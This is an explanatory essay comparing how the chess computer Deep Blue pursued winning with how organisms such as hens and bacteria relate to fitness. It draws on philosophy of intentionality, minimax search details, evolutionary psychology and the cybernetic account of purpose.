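# Deep Blue, organisms and goals: whether a chess machine pursues its objective in a way that living things do not

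## What the question asks

Deep Blue was an IBM chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov, the world champion, in a six-game match in May 1997. The match was tied after five games, with one win each and three draws, and Kasparov lost the sixth in 19 moves. To choose a move, Deep Blue searched through possible continuations of the game and compared the resulting positions by how good they were for winning.

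Birds build nests because, over many generations, the birds that built them left more descendants than the birds that did not. But no bird compares possible futures by counting the descendants in each and then acts to bring about the one with more. In *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), the American psychologist William James gave the usual definition of instinct as acting so as to produce certain ends "without foresight of the ends". He objected to saying that an animal has an "instinct of self-preservation", because this implies that the animal obeys an abstract idea it has almost certainly never formed. On his account, a cat runs after a mouse because it sees a small running thing.

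The question is whether a chess machine such as Deep Blue pursues winning in a way that living things do not pursue survival and reproduction. It is difficult partly because "goal", "purpose" and "intend" each have several meanings. If one person says that Deep Blue had a goal and another denies it, they may be using the word in different senses and not actually disagree.

### Intentionality and intention

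Intentionality is a philosopher's word for aboutness, the power of a mental state to be about something or to stand for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* warns against confusing it with intention. If a woman remembers that the bakery closes at six, her memory has intentionality because it is about the bakery, even if she isn't planning anything. An intention is a commitment to doing something or bringing something about, and she has one once she decides to reach the bakery before six. Her intention has intentionality too, because it is about going to the bakery, but so do her beliefs, hopes and fears, most of which don't commit her to doing anything. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (1998) says that aboutness has "only a peripheral connection" to the ordinary idea of intending.

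A mental state can be about something that does not exist. Allen (2001), in *Intentionality*, gives the example of wanting to ride a unicorn to explain what interested Franz Brentano, the nineteenth-century philosopher who brought the notion of aboutness into modern philosophy. Brentano thought that only mental phenomena had this feature. Yet most of the positions that Deep Blue examined never occurred on the board, and its internal states stood for them in at least some sense. Philosophers dispute whether they did so in their own right or only because programmers had given the symbols that use. Neither answer would show that Deep Blue intended to win, because a machine might have states about chess positions without intending anything, just as a person can know a bakery's hours without intending to go there.

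### Four things that people call a goal

A system's "goal" sometimes means the result for which its maker, or natural selection, favoured it. "Objective" is a clearer word for this result, which an observer can use to judge how well the system performs, whether or not anything inside the system represents it. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, a paper about what AI systems may come to pursue through training, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) call this a system's purpose and illustrate it with a bottle cap. The cap keeps water in the bottle because a person searched through possible designs for one that would, although the cap itself does not search for anything.

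At other times people mean only the result that the system's behaviour tends towards. Hubinger and colleagues use the term "behavioral objective" for roughly the aim that an observer with perfect methods would infer from behaviour alone. They admit that arguably everything has one, even a brick, since an observer can always credit a thing with the aim of doing exactly what it does. Such a description is true but doesn't help the observer predict anything. A behavioural goal is worth mentioning when a system reaches the same result by different routes as its circumstances change, because knowing the result then helps an observer predict what will happen next.

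A stricter use reserves the word for a result that the system represents, meaning that some state inside it stands for the result and helps to produce the behaviour. In a thermostat, as Allen points out, the tension of a metal coil and the expansion of the plastic housing both vary with the temperature of the room, but only the coil switches the furnace. If a representation has to control behaviour, the coil qualifies and the housing does not, though some philosophers think it absurd to call even the coil a representation. Hubinger and colleagues say that a system optimizes only if it also searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that score high on an objective represented inside it. A system could therefore, at least in principle, represent a goal without searching for the best way to reach it. An animal, for example, might have some idea of food in a certain place and go there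 without comparing that course with any other.

Finally, a person's goal may be what she intends. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) credits Michael Bratman, among other philosophers, with stressing that intention involves commitment and is more than the strongest desire of the moment. Someone may badly want to leave her job without intending to. Once she decides to leave, she has committed herself to leaving and can start to plan around it. The commitment can also exist before any behaviour does. A man may intend to write a book review before opening the book, and an observer who went by his behaviour would not find that goal.

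### The chess machine and a hen

Deep Blue's objective was to win at chess, because IBM's engineers built it for that. Its behaviour also tended towards winning, and it varied its moves to suit its opponent's replies. The case that it represented its objective is strong but needs a qualification. The machine held chess positions in a form its program could work with, and it scored them. When a search stopped before the end of the game, the program was comparing these scores. The designers expected high scores to go with winning, but a high score is not itself a win, so for much of a game a stand-in for the objective guided Deep Blue.

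Intention is the hardest of the four to attribute to Deep Blue. In MIT Technology Review's *Higher Games* (2007), the philosopher Daniel Dennett observed that computers do not know when to accept a draw. A human player who offers a draw or resigns is weighing the game against the rest of life, including boredom and the respect of other players. A chess computer has nothing else to weigh, so its makers must supply an arbitrary rule or let its handlers decide. If commitment means keeping to one goal while others compete with it, Deep Blue could not be committed, because it had only one goal. One could reply that a system with only one goal can intend to achieve it without commitment. Which view is right depends on what intending requires.

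A hen sitting on eggs has an objective in the sense that natural selection supplies one. That objective is fitness, roughly the offspring or gene copies she can expect to contribute to later generations. Calling it an objective does not imply a designer, because selection did not plan it. Hubinger and colleagues compare evolution to a designer's search only as an analogy, which they say they do not expect to survive close scrutiny.

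The tendency of a broody hen's behaviour is harder to name than that of Deep Blue's. "Leaving descendants", "hatching chicks" and "sitting on a nestful of eggs" all fit a hen on her own nest, but they don't fit every case equally well. James quoted the German writer G. H. Schneider's observation that wild ducks steal eggs from one another, and added that broody hens will sit where there are no eggs at all. A duck gains no descendants from another duck's eggs and a hen hatches nothing from an empty nest, so "sitting" fits the behaviour in these cases better than "reproducing" does. These are uncontrolled field reports from the nineteenth century, but they at least show how an observer could test one description of a behavioural goal against another, by finding a situation in which the behaviour produces one result without the other.

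James thought that a hen on her first nest has no inkling of chicks, and that the eggs are simply an object she finds it right to sit on. People who quote him on blind instinct tend to forget that he made an exception for a hen that has already hatched a brood. She can hardly sit on her second nest in perfect blindness, he wrote, because memory must bring some expectation of the result, and the idea of the chickens would probably encourage her. If he was right, two hens can behave alike in the same situation although only one of them represents a goal. James inferred this from what memory ought to do and did not test it. Even the experienced hen, in his account, expects chicks rather than a number of descendants, so neither hen represents fitness as a goal.

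As for intention, persistence is poor evidence of commitment to a goal. A hen may stay on her eggs for weeks, but Schneider explained this by a bodily disposition together with the sight of the eggs, which would keep her there whether or not she was committed to anything.

In both cases, then, there is a gap between the objective and what guides behaviour from moment to moment. Deep Blue used a position's score as a substitute for winning, and the hen is guided by eggs or expected chicks rather than by fitness itself. Deep Blue's gap was narrower, and it disappeared when the search reached checkmate. Anyone who claims that this makes the two different in kind would have to explain why the size of the gap matters so much, or else base the difference on something else, such as the comparison of possible futures.

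### Three possible answers

The machine may have something that organisms lack. The best-known form of this answer comes from Hubinger and colleagues, who treat internal search as the mark of a system that pursues a goal and hold that plants, for instance, are not "trying" to achieve anything. They credit human brains with search, though for ends other than fitness, as when someone decides not to have children. Since people also compare possible futures, when planning a journey for example, "organisms" in this answer must mean either most organisms or organisms in relation to fitness.

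The opposite answer is that organisms have something the machine lacks. The philosopher John Searle defended a version of this view in which a computer's states have only the meaning its users give them. While the match was still level, the computer scientist David Gelernter defended the view in *How Hard Is Chess*, an article for Time magazine. He wrote of Deep Blue, "It can win at chess, but not because it wants to." People need their minds to do arithmetic, he argued, but nobody concludes that a pocket calculator has a mind. They conclude that arithmetic can be done without one, and he thought Deep Blue showed the same about chess. This argument shows that playing well does not prove a machine wants to win, but it does not show that the machine has no wants. For that, Gelernter relied on the claim, which he took to be obvious, that the machine cares about nothing.

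The remaining answer, defended mainly by Dennett, is that the difference is one of degree or of description. Dennett argued that Kasparov's brain is also a massively parallel search engine "so far as we know", with excellent ways of ignoring unpromising lines. The qualification matters because his case rested partly on the fact that nobody, including Kasparov, knew how Kasparov's brain found its moves. He was also comparing the machine with a grandmaster, and a likeness between those two does not automatically extend to a hen. For the hen, the argument has to rely more on description. A biologist can describe the hen as maximizing expected fitness by carrying out inherited routines, and an engineer can describe Deep Blue as maximizing the score of its position by carrying out instructions. In both cases the maximizing explains why the behaviour occurs, the routines or instructions explain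 how, and the two explanations are compatible. Defenders of a real difference can accept all this and still point out that the score is a number inside the machine, while fitness is not a quantity inside the hen.

Distinguishing the four senses resolves some of the conflict. Gelernter denied that Deep Blue wanted to win, while Dennett was talking about how a player picks a move, so they could both be right on those points. They do disagree about whether a computer could have a mind. Gelernter thought that no computer of the familiar kind ever could, and Dennett saw no reason why a machine with trillions of moving parts should not have one.

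Whether any of these systems is conscious is a separate question, since an observer can establish a system's objective and the tendency of its behaviour without knowing whether it experiences anything. On some theories the same holds for what it represents. According to the philosopher Ruth Millikan, as Allen describes her view, a state has intentionality, or is about something, if similar states helped earlier systems to survive by corresponding to that thing. When antelope browse on certain African acacias, the trees release ethylene, and acacias up to 50 yards downwind respond by putting more tannin into their leaves. Allen argues that the gas has intentionality by Millikan's standard, although acacias presumably have no minds. Millikan's theory also allows the reverse case, in which a chance duplicate of a human being, lacking the required history, might be conscious and yet have no beliefs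 or desires. Searle, by contrast, required some awareness of the link between a symbol and what it stands for, though Allen complains that he left unclear what this awareness is. Gelernter, too, held that a mind must be able to enjoy and care, among other things. Consciousness matters to the comparison of Deep Blue with a hen only on positions like Searle's and Gelernter's, which make some form of awareness or feeling a condition of having goals.

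## How Deep Blue chose a move

Deep Blue chose most of its moves by searching a tree of possible continuations. The root of the tree is the current position. Each legal move is a branch that leads to a new position, and the opponent's possible replies branch from there. Chess programmers measure search depth in plies, where one ply is one move by one player.

Shannon (1950) worked out the basic design of chess programs at Bell Telephone Laboratories in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*. Hsu (1999), who designed Deep Blue's chess chips, wrote in *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips* that chess programs still followed this design half a century later.

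Suppose first that a machine could follow every line of play to the end of the game. Each line would finish in a win, a draw or a loss, which the program could score as +1, 0 and −1. It would then work backwards. Where it is the machine's turn, a position is worth as much as the best position the machine can move to. Where it is the opponent's turn, a position is worth only as much as the worst one, from the machine's side, that the opponent can move to, because the calculation assumes that the opponent will find the most damaging reply. Working back to the present in this way gives a score for every move now available, and the machine plays the move with the highest score. Programmers call the rule minimax, because it takes a minimum at one level of the tree and a maximum at the next. For a search of two plies it gives

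value of move i = minⱼ f(Pᵢⱼ)

where Pᵢⱼ is the position after the machine's move i and the opponent's reply j, and f is the function that scores positions. The machine plays the move for which this value is largest.

Winning, drawing and losing would be the only things that guided such a machine, but nobody can build one for chess. Shannon reckoned that a typical position offers about 30 legal moves, so a move and a reply give roughly a thousand possibilities, and a game of 40 moves gives about 10¹²⁰ variations. A computer that examined one variation every microsecond would need more than 10⁹⁰ years to choose its first move. He therefore proposed to stop the search early and estimate which side stood better. The rule that makes this estimate is the evaluation function. In the example he gave, each side has a total, and the score of the position is White's total minus Black's. A side's total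 is

200K + 9Q + 5R + 3(B + N) + P − 0.5W + 0.1M + …

The first six letters count the side's kings, queens, rooks, bishops, knights and pawns. W counts three kinds of weakness among its pawns, M counts its legal moves, and the dots leave room for further terms. The king's weight of 200 is more than all the other terms could add up to, and Shannon admitted that this brought checkmate into the formula artificially. He also warned that the principles behind the other terms were generalizations from many games, and that particular positions could probably contradict any of them.

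### A worked example

*Deep Blue* (Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, 2001), an account of the machine by its builders, omits the details of how it handled checkmate, so the numbers in this example are invented. A pawn is worth 1 and checkmate 10,000, and positive scores favour White. The program plays White and can choose from three moves, A, B and C.

The program searches two plies deep, examining each of White's moves and Black's replies to it. After A, Black can reach a position worth +1 or +3. Black will pick the first, so A is worth +1. After B, Black can reach a position worth +3 or checkmate White, so B is worth −10,000. C sacrifices White's queen and leads to −9 or −8, so it is worth −9. The program plays A because it has the highest value.

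A third ply gives White an answer to each reply. A is now worth +2. B still loses, because Black's checkmate ends the game before White can answer. After C, White can give checkmate whichever reply Black chooses, so C is worth +10,000 and the program plays it. At two plies, the program had scored the queen sacrifice far too low. The third ply corrected this without any new knowledge of chess, because it reached finished games instead of positions where the program could only count pieces.

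If checkmate instead counts as 0 for both sides and nothing else in the program changes, the program plays A and passes up a forced win to be two pawns ahead. After C, White can still give mate, but mate is now worth 0. White's best alternative is worth −8, so C is worth 0. After B, Black can give mate for 0 or allow White a position worth +4. Black does better with 0, so B is also worth 0. A is still worth +2, more than either B or C.

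| White's move | Two plies | Three plies | Three plies, mate counted as 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1 | +2 | +2 |
| B | −10,000 | −10,000 | 0 |
| C | −9 | +10,000 | 0 |
| Move played | A | C | A |

In the last column, the program generates the same moves, applies the same minimax rule and values the pieces the same way as in the column before, so it searches exactly as well. But it no longer searches for a win, and because B and C are now equal, it has no basis for choosing between checkmating its opponent and being checkmated.

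A chess machine's score for checkmate has a good claim to represent its objective, winning, by the test used to choose the thermostat's coil over its housing. The score goes with won positions, and changing it can change the machine's move.

### Pruning and extending the search

Deep Blue ran its search on an IBM computer with 30 processors, which controlled 480 chips built only for chess. One processor searched the first few plies and divided the resulting positions among the others. They searched a few plies more and passed their positions to the chips, which completed the search. In Hsu's example of a 12-ply search, each of these stages covers four plies and multiplies the number of positions by about a thousand.

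During the 1997 match, Deep Blue examined an average of 126 million positions a second in searches that lasted more than a minute. In three minutes it reached an average full-width depth of 12.2 plies, meaning it followed every line to that depth unless it could prove that the line would not affect its choice. It won the match against Kasparov 3.5 to 2.5. An earlier version with 216 chips had lost to him 4 to 2 in 1996.

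The proofs came from alpha-beta pruning. In the worked example, suppose the program is searching two plies deep and has already found that A is worth +1. It then finds a reply to C that leads to −9. It can drop C without looking at Black's other reply, because that reply could only leave C's value at −9 or lower it.

How much work the program saves depends on the order in which it examines moves. If it examines Black's mating reply to B first, it can stop there, but if it examines the +3 first, it has to go on to the other reply. Hsu wrote that alpha-beta lets a program search about twice as deep as plain minimax when the best moves come first, but saves nothing when the worst moves come first. The chips therefore generated captures before other moves, beginning with those in which a low-value piece takes a high-value one. Hsu put Deep Blue's search at close to 40 billion positions per move,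 and estimated that pruning made the search up to 40 billion times faster.

A fixed depth creates another problem. If the search stops just after White captures a queen, White appears to be a queen ahead even when Black is about to recapture. Deep Blue's chips therefore searched captures and some checks beyond the normal limit until the position was calm enough to score, a method called quiescence search. Hsu cites an early measurement in which a program with quiescence search played as well as one without it that searched four plies deeper.

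The designers also wanted the machine to follow forcing lines, in which one player's moves leave the other few reasonable replies. Strong human players calculate such lines far deeper than any machine could by searching all lines equally. One such player, Mike Valvo, had beaten the earlier machine Deep Thought in a correspondence match by searching much deeper than it did.

If every forcing move prolonged the search, the search might never end. Campbell and colleagues solved this with a system of credits. When a player had only one good move, or very few, the program could give that player credit in quarters of a ply. Each player's credits accumulated separately along each line. When a player's credit passed 2, the program converted the excess into extra depth and took the same amount from the other player's credit. For example, a credit of 2.5 added one ply, and a credit of 3.25 added two.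 A player with only one legal move, usually an escape from check, could receive a large credit. The program also looked for threats by letting one side pass its turn. If that side then lost quickly, its opponent had a threat.

In the worked example, an extension of this kind could let a search with a normal depth of two plies find the mate after C if Black's replies were forced. Campbell and colleagues estimated that the extensions usually reduced Deep Blue's full-width search depth by two plies. But the extensions also let it follow forcing lines to about 40 plies during the match.

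### What the score measured

Most of the lines that Deep Blue examined stopped well short of the end of the game, so it scored them with an evaluation function, which essentially added up the values of a position's features. The chips could recognize about 8,000 features, such as a particular piece on a particular square, a trapped knight or a weak pawn. The program adjusted some of the values during the search as pieces left the board.

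One set of features concerned rooks on files, the columns of the chessboard. A rook usually has more scope on a file without pawns, and Shannon had listed the advice to put rooks on open files among his principles. Deep Blue's version of this advice was a table of 192 entries for each colour. The chip scanned the board one file at a time and checked five things:

- whether an enemy pawn stood on the file;
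- whether a friendly pawn stood on it;
- which of four kinds of obstacle the rook faced, such as a well-protected enemy pawn;
- whether the player had no rooks, one or two there that were not behind friendly pawns;
- how close the file was to the centre, on a scale of four.

The combinations of these answers give the 192 entries (2 × 2 × 4 × 3 × 4). Each entry held a value that went straight into the total and two multipliers, from a half to two, for files next to the enemy king. One multiplier applied when the players had castled on opposite sides, and the other when they had castled on the same side. The multiplied value went into a separate score for king safety, which the program scaled down as pieces left the board, almost to nothing by the endgame.

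The designers point out that, because of the scaling, Deep Blue tended to trade pieces when its king was less safe than its opponent's, since each trade reduced the penalty. The machine did not need to represent trading as a separate goal to behave this way, though an observer might call it one of the machine's goals in such positions.

Another rule in the table covered pawns that could capture an enemy pawn. Such a pawn might soon leave the file, so a rook behind it received about half the value of an unblocked file. Campbell and colleagues call this feature critically important in the second game of the 1997 match, which Deep Blue won.

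Kasparov described the machine's play very differently. Nautilus' *Why the Chess Computer Deep Blue Played Like a Human* (2014) quotes him as writing that it had turned down a decisive short-term advantage, "showing a very human sense of danger". The designers do not connect the rook rule with any particular move, so it may not explain the move that impressed him. Still, the rule shows how a refinement in the scoring could greatly affect a game without the machine having any sense of danger.

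People set most of the values by hand. The team also used two automated tools, and with one of them it found that the values for the pawns sheltering a king were too low and raised them before the match. Later chess programs have learned their evaluations, but learning was only a minor aid for Deep Blue. The team also changed some of the values between games of the match, so what the machine maximized could differ from one game to the next, although its objective in every game was to win.

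"Chess computers optimize precisely what their programmers tell them to optimize," Hsu wrote. He added that this sometimes produced strange play, which the team had to correct with chess knowledge that no chess book covers. Human players had never needed to write that knowledge down. His remark is about the evaluation function, where what the programmers had specified could differ from what they wanted.

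### Where winning was represented

Winning entered Deep Blue's calculation in two places. When a line reached checkmate, the program scored it by the rules of chess instead of estimating who stood better. The program could also give a line extra credit for a threat of checkmate, so it tended to search further where the end of the game might be near.

The other place was a set of endgame databases, which covered every position with five or fewer pieces, counting pawns and kings, and some positions with six. For each position they stored a single bit recording whether it was lost. The bit does not separate wins from draws, but a program can tell them apart because a position is won if some move leaves the opponent in a lost position. When the search reached a position with a known result, the program gave it a two-part score. The known result came first, and the ordinary evaluation only broke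 ties. When defending, the program would therefore choose the drawn position with the best evaluation, but would never prefer a lost position to a drawn one because it evaluated better.

The endgame databases were not critical against Kasparov. Only the fourth game of the 1997 match came close to an endgame that would have required them, and the chips already held enough information to recognize the draws that could have arisen in that game.

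In all other positions, Deep Blue used the sum of features as a substitute for winning. In the worked example, changing the value of checkmate changed the move because some lines ended in checkmate. If the search from a quiet position reached no finished game, the program would play the same move whether checkmate counted as 10,000 or 0. To show that a representation of winning was controlling Deep Blue at such a moment, someone would have to argue that the features represented winning indirectly. The designers did choose the features because they usually accompanied winning, but philosophers dispute whether that is enough to make them mean anything to the machine.

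Kasparov resigned both of the games that Deep Blue won in 1997. Deep Blue's search did not include resignation, which is not a move on the board, and a search of the kind Shannon described continues to checkmate. According to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Kasparov versus Deep Blue 1997*, the position that Kasparov resigned in the second game was possibly a draw. If so, Deep Blue achieved its objective in that game without reaching a won position.

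### Moves that needed no search

At the start of a game, Deep Blue could play from an opening book, a stored list of positions with a move for each. The book contained about 4,000 positions, and the grandmaster Joel Benjamin was its main author, with help from three others. When a position was in the book, the machine played the stored move without searching, but it had already searched every position in the book during overnight checks before the game.

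A second resource, the extended book, drew on 700,000 games between grandmasters. For each move that had occurred in a given position, a formula combined several signs of quality:

- how often players had chosen it;
- how strong those players were;
- how recently they had played it;
- how their games had turned out;
- whether commentators had praised or criticized it.

The result was a bonus or penalty of up to about half a pawn. Deep Blue normally added this to the move's search score, so it would choose a move with a bonus of 10 points if that move scored no more than 10 points below the best alternative in the search. When one move's bonus was far larger than the others', the machine could play that move without searching.

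In the second game of the 1997 match, Deep Blue took its first nine moves from the opening book and the next eight from the extended book, so it played more than a third of its 45 moves without comparing possible futures. In the final game, Kasparov made a pawn move that he knew could provoke a strong sacrifice, because he assumed the sacrifice was not in Deep Blue's book. It was, and the machine gave up a knight.

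Someone watching the board could not have told whether the sacrifice came from a stored move or a search. In the worked example, the program gives up its queen because it has found a mate. In the final game, Deep Blue gave up its knight because it had a stored response to that position, which is closer to James's cat running after a mouse than to a player foreseeing a result. The comparison is imperfect because people put the move in the book to help Deep Blue win, whereas natural selection shaped the cat without any purpose. Still, anyone who says that Deep Blue pursued winning by comparing futures has to either make an exception for stored moves or include the work that people and machine did before the game.

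### The opponent, the match and the clock

Deep Blue had no representation of Kasparov as a person. It could not see the board or pick up a piece, so people did both for it. *Kasparov versus Deep Blue*, an account of the rematch, describes how spectators could tell from Kasparov's face what he thought of his position. He also took off his watch at the start and put it back on when he considered the game over. Deep Blue received none of this information. Its search represented the opponent as a rule that chose the lowest score at every second ply, and that rule would have been the same for a beginner.

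Deep Blue was also immune to some kinds of pressure. In Horgan's 1996 interview, *The Deep Blue Team Plots Its Next Move*, the team recalled the end of the first game that year, when Kasparov was trying to checkmate the machine. Deep Blue had calculated that it was one step ahead and ignored the threat. "You can't bluff it," said Murray Campbell, one of the designers. The team's manager, Chung-Jen Tan, thought a human player would have been scared.

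Deep Blue's ignorance of its opponent had one partial exception, a table of adjustments to the value of a draw, which chess programmers call "contempt". A draw normally scored 0. The table could lower that score, so that the machine would accept a slightly worse position to avoid a draw, or raise it, so that the machine would settle for a draw when it stood slightly better. The adjustment depended on the opponent, the state of the match and the pieces left on the board. It did not describe that opponent, though, and Campbell and colleagues do not mention any part of the machine that worked out what Kasparov was like.

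Deep Blue also could not take the match as a whole into account, because its search never went past the end of the current game. Its team chose a set of openings for each game with the match score in mind and decided what to do about draws. In the fifth game of 1996, Kasparov offered a draw at move 23. The program never accepted draws, so the decision fell to the team, who declined, and the machine lost. The episode fits Dennett's point that a chess computer has nothing to weigh a draw against.

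Apart from the board, the machine tracked only the clock. Before each search it set a normal time limit, roughly the time remaining divided by the number of moves left before the next deadline. It also set a longer limit of about a third of the remaining time, which the designers called the panic time. The machine went past the normal limit if, for example, the score of its best move had just dropped by 15 points or more. It did this often, but used all of its panic time only once in the 1997 match. When the score fell, the "panic" consisted only of comparing two scores and continuing to search.

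### Whether this was artificial intelligence

IBM's website for the matches said that Deep Blue did not use artificial intelligence. In *Does Deep-Blue use AI?*, a short 1997 paper, Korf disagreed. He granted that IBM's answer made sense if artificial intelligence meant simulating human thought, because no human examines 200 million positions a second. But the field had always included methods that do not resemble human thought. Minimax came from the game theory of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, and researchers in artificial intelligence added approximate evaluation and alpha-beta pruning in the 1950s. Korf argued that if any technique deserved to be called artificial intelligence, this combination did.

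Tan had taken the opposite view in the interview with Horgan. He said that the chess project "is not AI", and that people use the term for a problem only until they understand it well enough to reduce it to computation. Korf suspected a commercial motive, since the term had acquired a bad reputation and IBM treated the matches as marketing. But IBM's history page, *Deep Blue*, now presents the victory as a sign that supercomputers and artificial intelligence could one day simulate human thinking.

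Korf and Tan both thought Deep Blue chose its moves by computation, in a way quite unlike a human player's. Neither argued about whether it had a goal.

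## The view that searching for an outcome makes the difference

Deep Blue compared outcomes before it moved, and winning was one of the outcomes it could recognize. Organisms normally act on inherited traits that natural selection favoured because they raised fitness in past generations. They do not normally work out which action would leave the most descendants. On this view, Deep Blue pursued its objective and organisms do not pursue theirs, though their behaviour often serves it very well.

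### Acting on inherited traits

In 1992, the evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides gave the view its usual wording by describing individual organisms as "adaptation-executers" rather than "fitness-maximizers". An adaptation is an inherited feature that spread because it helped earlier organisms, or their relatives, to reproduce. Eyes are an adaptation, and the human taste for salt may be another.

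Tooby and Cosmides illustrated the difference with Susan, a woman who salts her eggs. Someone who thinks of people as maximizing fitness will ask how the salt helps Susan leave more descendants. Tooby and Cosmides would ask what inherited mechanism makes her like salt, and how well that mechanism suited the need for salt and the chances of finding it in the Pleistocene, which ended about 12,000 years ago. Selection explains why Susan has the mechanism, but only the mechanism operates when she salts her eggs. Tooby and Cosmides allowed that some mechanisms probably seek goals, such as keeping warm or protecting an infant. But they thought that no mechanism has the goal of leaving as many offspring as possible, and they doubted that any computational system could have such a goal.

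Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about artificial intelligence, used the taste for sugar to explain their phrase in a 2007 essay. Sugar and fat were once scarce and valuable, so people who liked them tended to leave more descendants. A taste bud senses certain molecules and sends signals to the brain that make a person want more of the same food. Nothing in this process measures reproduction, so people still like sugar where it is cheap and overeating does harm. Yudkowsky and Grognor suggest in *Adaptation Executors* that if taste did follow fitness, people who ate too many calories and too few micronutrients might begin to find lettuce delicious and cheeseburgers distasteful.

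Contraception is the other standard example. Sexual desire raised fitness because sex often led to children, and people still feel it when they use contraception. The example is weaker than it seems, because a couple who have two children instead of six may give those two a better start and end up with as many grandchildren. People who choose to have no children, and do not help their relatives raise more, are a clearer case.

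One could object that organisms are only making mistakes. Perhaps people maximize the fitness they expect, and their expectations come from a world without ice cream or condoms. Deep Blue's expectations could also be wrong, and nobody concludes from a lost game that it was pursuing something other than a win. But correcting a mistaken expectation can show whether someone was wrong about the means or had a different aim. In the worked example, the program gave up its queen once a third ply had revealed the checkmate. If people ate ice cream because they wrongly expected it to help them leave descendants, learning the truth should likewise change what they want. But ice cream tastes no worse to them afterwards, and those who do eat less of it usually want to be healthy or to look better.

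### Search and control

Hubinger and colleagues draw a related contrast by defining an optimizer as a system that both searches internally and represents an objective. Deep Blue meets this definition because of the algorithm it ran, and would have met it even if it had lost every game.

Search matters to Hubinger and colleagues partly because a system that computes its actions from an objective should keep serving that objective when circumstances change. Fixed responses work only while the world resembles the one that shaped them. A hedgehog rolls into a ball when it senses danger, for example, which does not protect it from a car. Hubinger and colleagues attribute novel human behaviour, such as building computers, to search in human brains. They acknowledge that they are assuming a link between search and coherent objectives, and that it is unclear whether search is either necessary or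 sufficient for such objectives.

Because the definition concerns the algorithm, an observer can easily be wrong about whether a system meets it. Portia spiders detour around obstacles when they hunt, even when this takes the prey out of sight. A spider appears to scan the ground carefully before it sets off, as if it were planning a route. But *Goal Attributions in Biology* (Okasha, 2022) reports that experiments have found that it does no planning. The spider chooses its direction at each moment by whether it can see horizontal lines, and this simple rule leads it to its prey by the most direct route.

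Demski (2019), in *Selection vs Control*, replied to Hubinger and colleagues that their definition leaves out many systems that are good at bringing about results. He divided optimization into two kinds. In selection, a process examines many possibilities, learns how good each one is, and settles on one. A poor candidate wastes only the effort of checking it. In control, a system has a single path through the world, and everything it does affects what it can do next. A heat-seeking missile is a controller, because it steers towards heat and cannot go back to try another route. *Control vs Selection*, a later essay, describes finding the same target by selection, using a hypothetical device that teleports its user to any point in space and back.

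Deep Blue did both selection and control. On the board it was a controller, since it could not take back a move. Inside its search it was selecting, since it could make and take back billions of moves before choosing one. Demski describes chess programs in general this way, and thinks that putting a search inside a controller is the best way anyone knows to make a controller powerful. If its scores were misleading, Deep Blue could succeed at selection by finding the highest-scoring move and still fail at control by losing the game.

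Demski accepts that chess programs differ from controllers that do not search, but he thinks that systems become "agent-like" at some earlier point. He says that a plant achieves complicated goals in complicated environments with no obvious representation of a target. He does not claim to have found a sharp boundary. He considers natural selection a clear case of selection, although it tests candidates by letting them live or die in the real world, which is more typical of control.

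### How a bacterium finds food

The bacterium *Escherichia coli* finds food by control alone. It swims by turning several long filaments, each with its own rotary motor. While the motors turn anticlockwise, the filaments form a bundle and push the cell forward in a fairly straight line, which biologists call a run. When one or more motors switch to clockwise, the bundle comes apart and the cell tumbles for about a tenth of a second. It then starts another run in a largely random direction. Where food is evenly concentrated, a run typically lasts about a second.

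The cell cannot aim itself at food, but it can put off its next tumble while conditions are improving. It does this in four steps:

1. Receptors at the cell's surface bind molecules of an attractant, such as the amino acid aspartate.
2. The receptors control an enzyme called CheA, which leads to the addition of phosphate to a protein called CheY. When CheY carries phosphate, it makes the motors more likely to turn clockwise, so the cell tumbles more often.
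3. When more attractant binds to the receptors, CheA becomes less active. Another protein keeps removing phosphate from CheY, so the signal to tumble weakens within a fraction of a second and the run continues.
4. Over a longer time, two other enzymes adjust the number of methyl groups, which are small chemical tags, on the receptors. This brings CheA back to its usual activity, and the cell tumbles at its usual rate again even if the concentration is still high.

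The fourth step gives the cell a short memory. The attractant on its receptors reflects the concentration now, but the methyl groups reflect the concentration a few seconds ago because they take that long to change. What lengthens a run is therefore, roughly,

present concentration − concentration a few seconds ago

and not the present concentration on its own.

In 1972, Robert Macnab and Daniel Koshland tested whether bacteria make this comparison over time or between one end of the cell and the other. They suddenly mixed *Salmonella*, a relative of *E. coli* that swims in the same way, into a solution with more attractant. The new concentration was the same everywhere, so the cells had no gradient to follow. They still stopped tumbling for a while, as if they were swimming towards the source of the attractant, which would be expected if they made the comparison over time.

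A small difference in the length of runs is enough to carry a cell towards food. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a cell swims 20 micrometres a second, and that its runs last two seconds when the concentration is rising and one second when it is falling. If half its runs go up the gradient and half go down, an average pair takes it 40 micrometres up and 20 down. It therefore moves a net 20 micrometres up the gradient every three seconds of swimming, without choosing a direction.

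Deep Blue could evaluate a move without making it on the board, whereas the bacterium finds out whether a direction is good by swimming in it. To search as Deep Blue did, the bacterium would have to internally represent several possible directions and the concentration it would meet in each, and compare them before it moved. Its mechanism contains one record of the recent past and does not represent any future state.

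The bacterium also contains nothing that represents fitness, or even nourishment. In the 1960s, the biochemist Julius Adler found that *E. coli* swims towards some chemicals that it cannot use as food and ignores others that it can. "Reaching attractants" therefore describes its behavioural goal better than "reaching food", just as "sitting" described the broody hen's goal better than "reproducing". The bacterium does well because attractants usually occurred alongside food where its ancestors lived.

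### The feedback account of purpose

On an older account, a system can have a purpose without any search. In *Behavior, purpose and teleology* (1943), Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow proposed that all purposeful behaviour requires negative feedback, in which signals from the goal correct an object's behaviour while it is under way, and the size of the remaining error controls what the object does next. According to *The Birth of Cybernetics*, the idea grew out of Wiener and Bigelow's attempt during the Second World War to build a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. The device was not a success, but the work led Wiener to think of purpose as reducing the gap between the current state and an intended one.

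Rosenblueth and colleagues studied an object's inputs, its outputs and how the two are related, and they left its internal workings aside. By this method, a guided missile and a person steering a boat towards a harbour could both have a purpose in exactly the same sense. Hubinger and colleagues later took the opposite approach and looked at internal workings.

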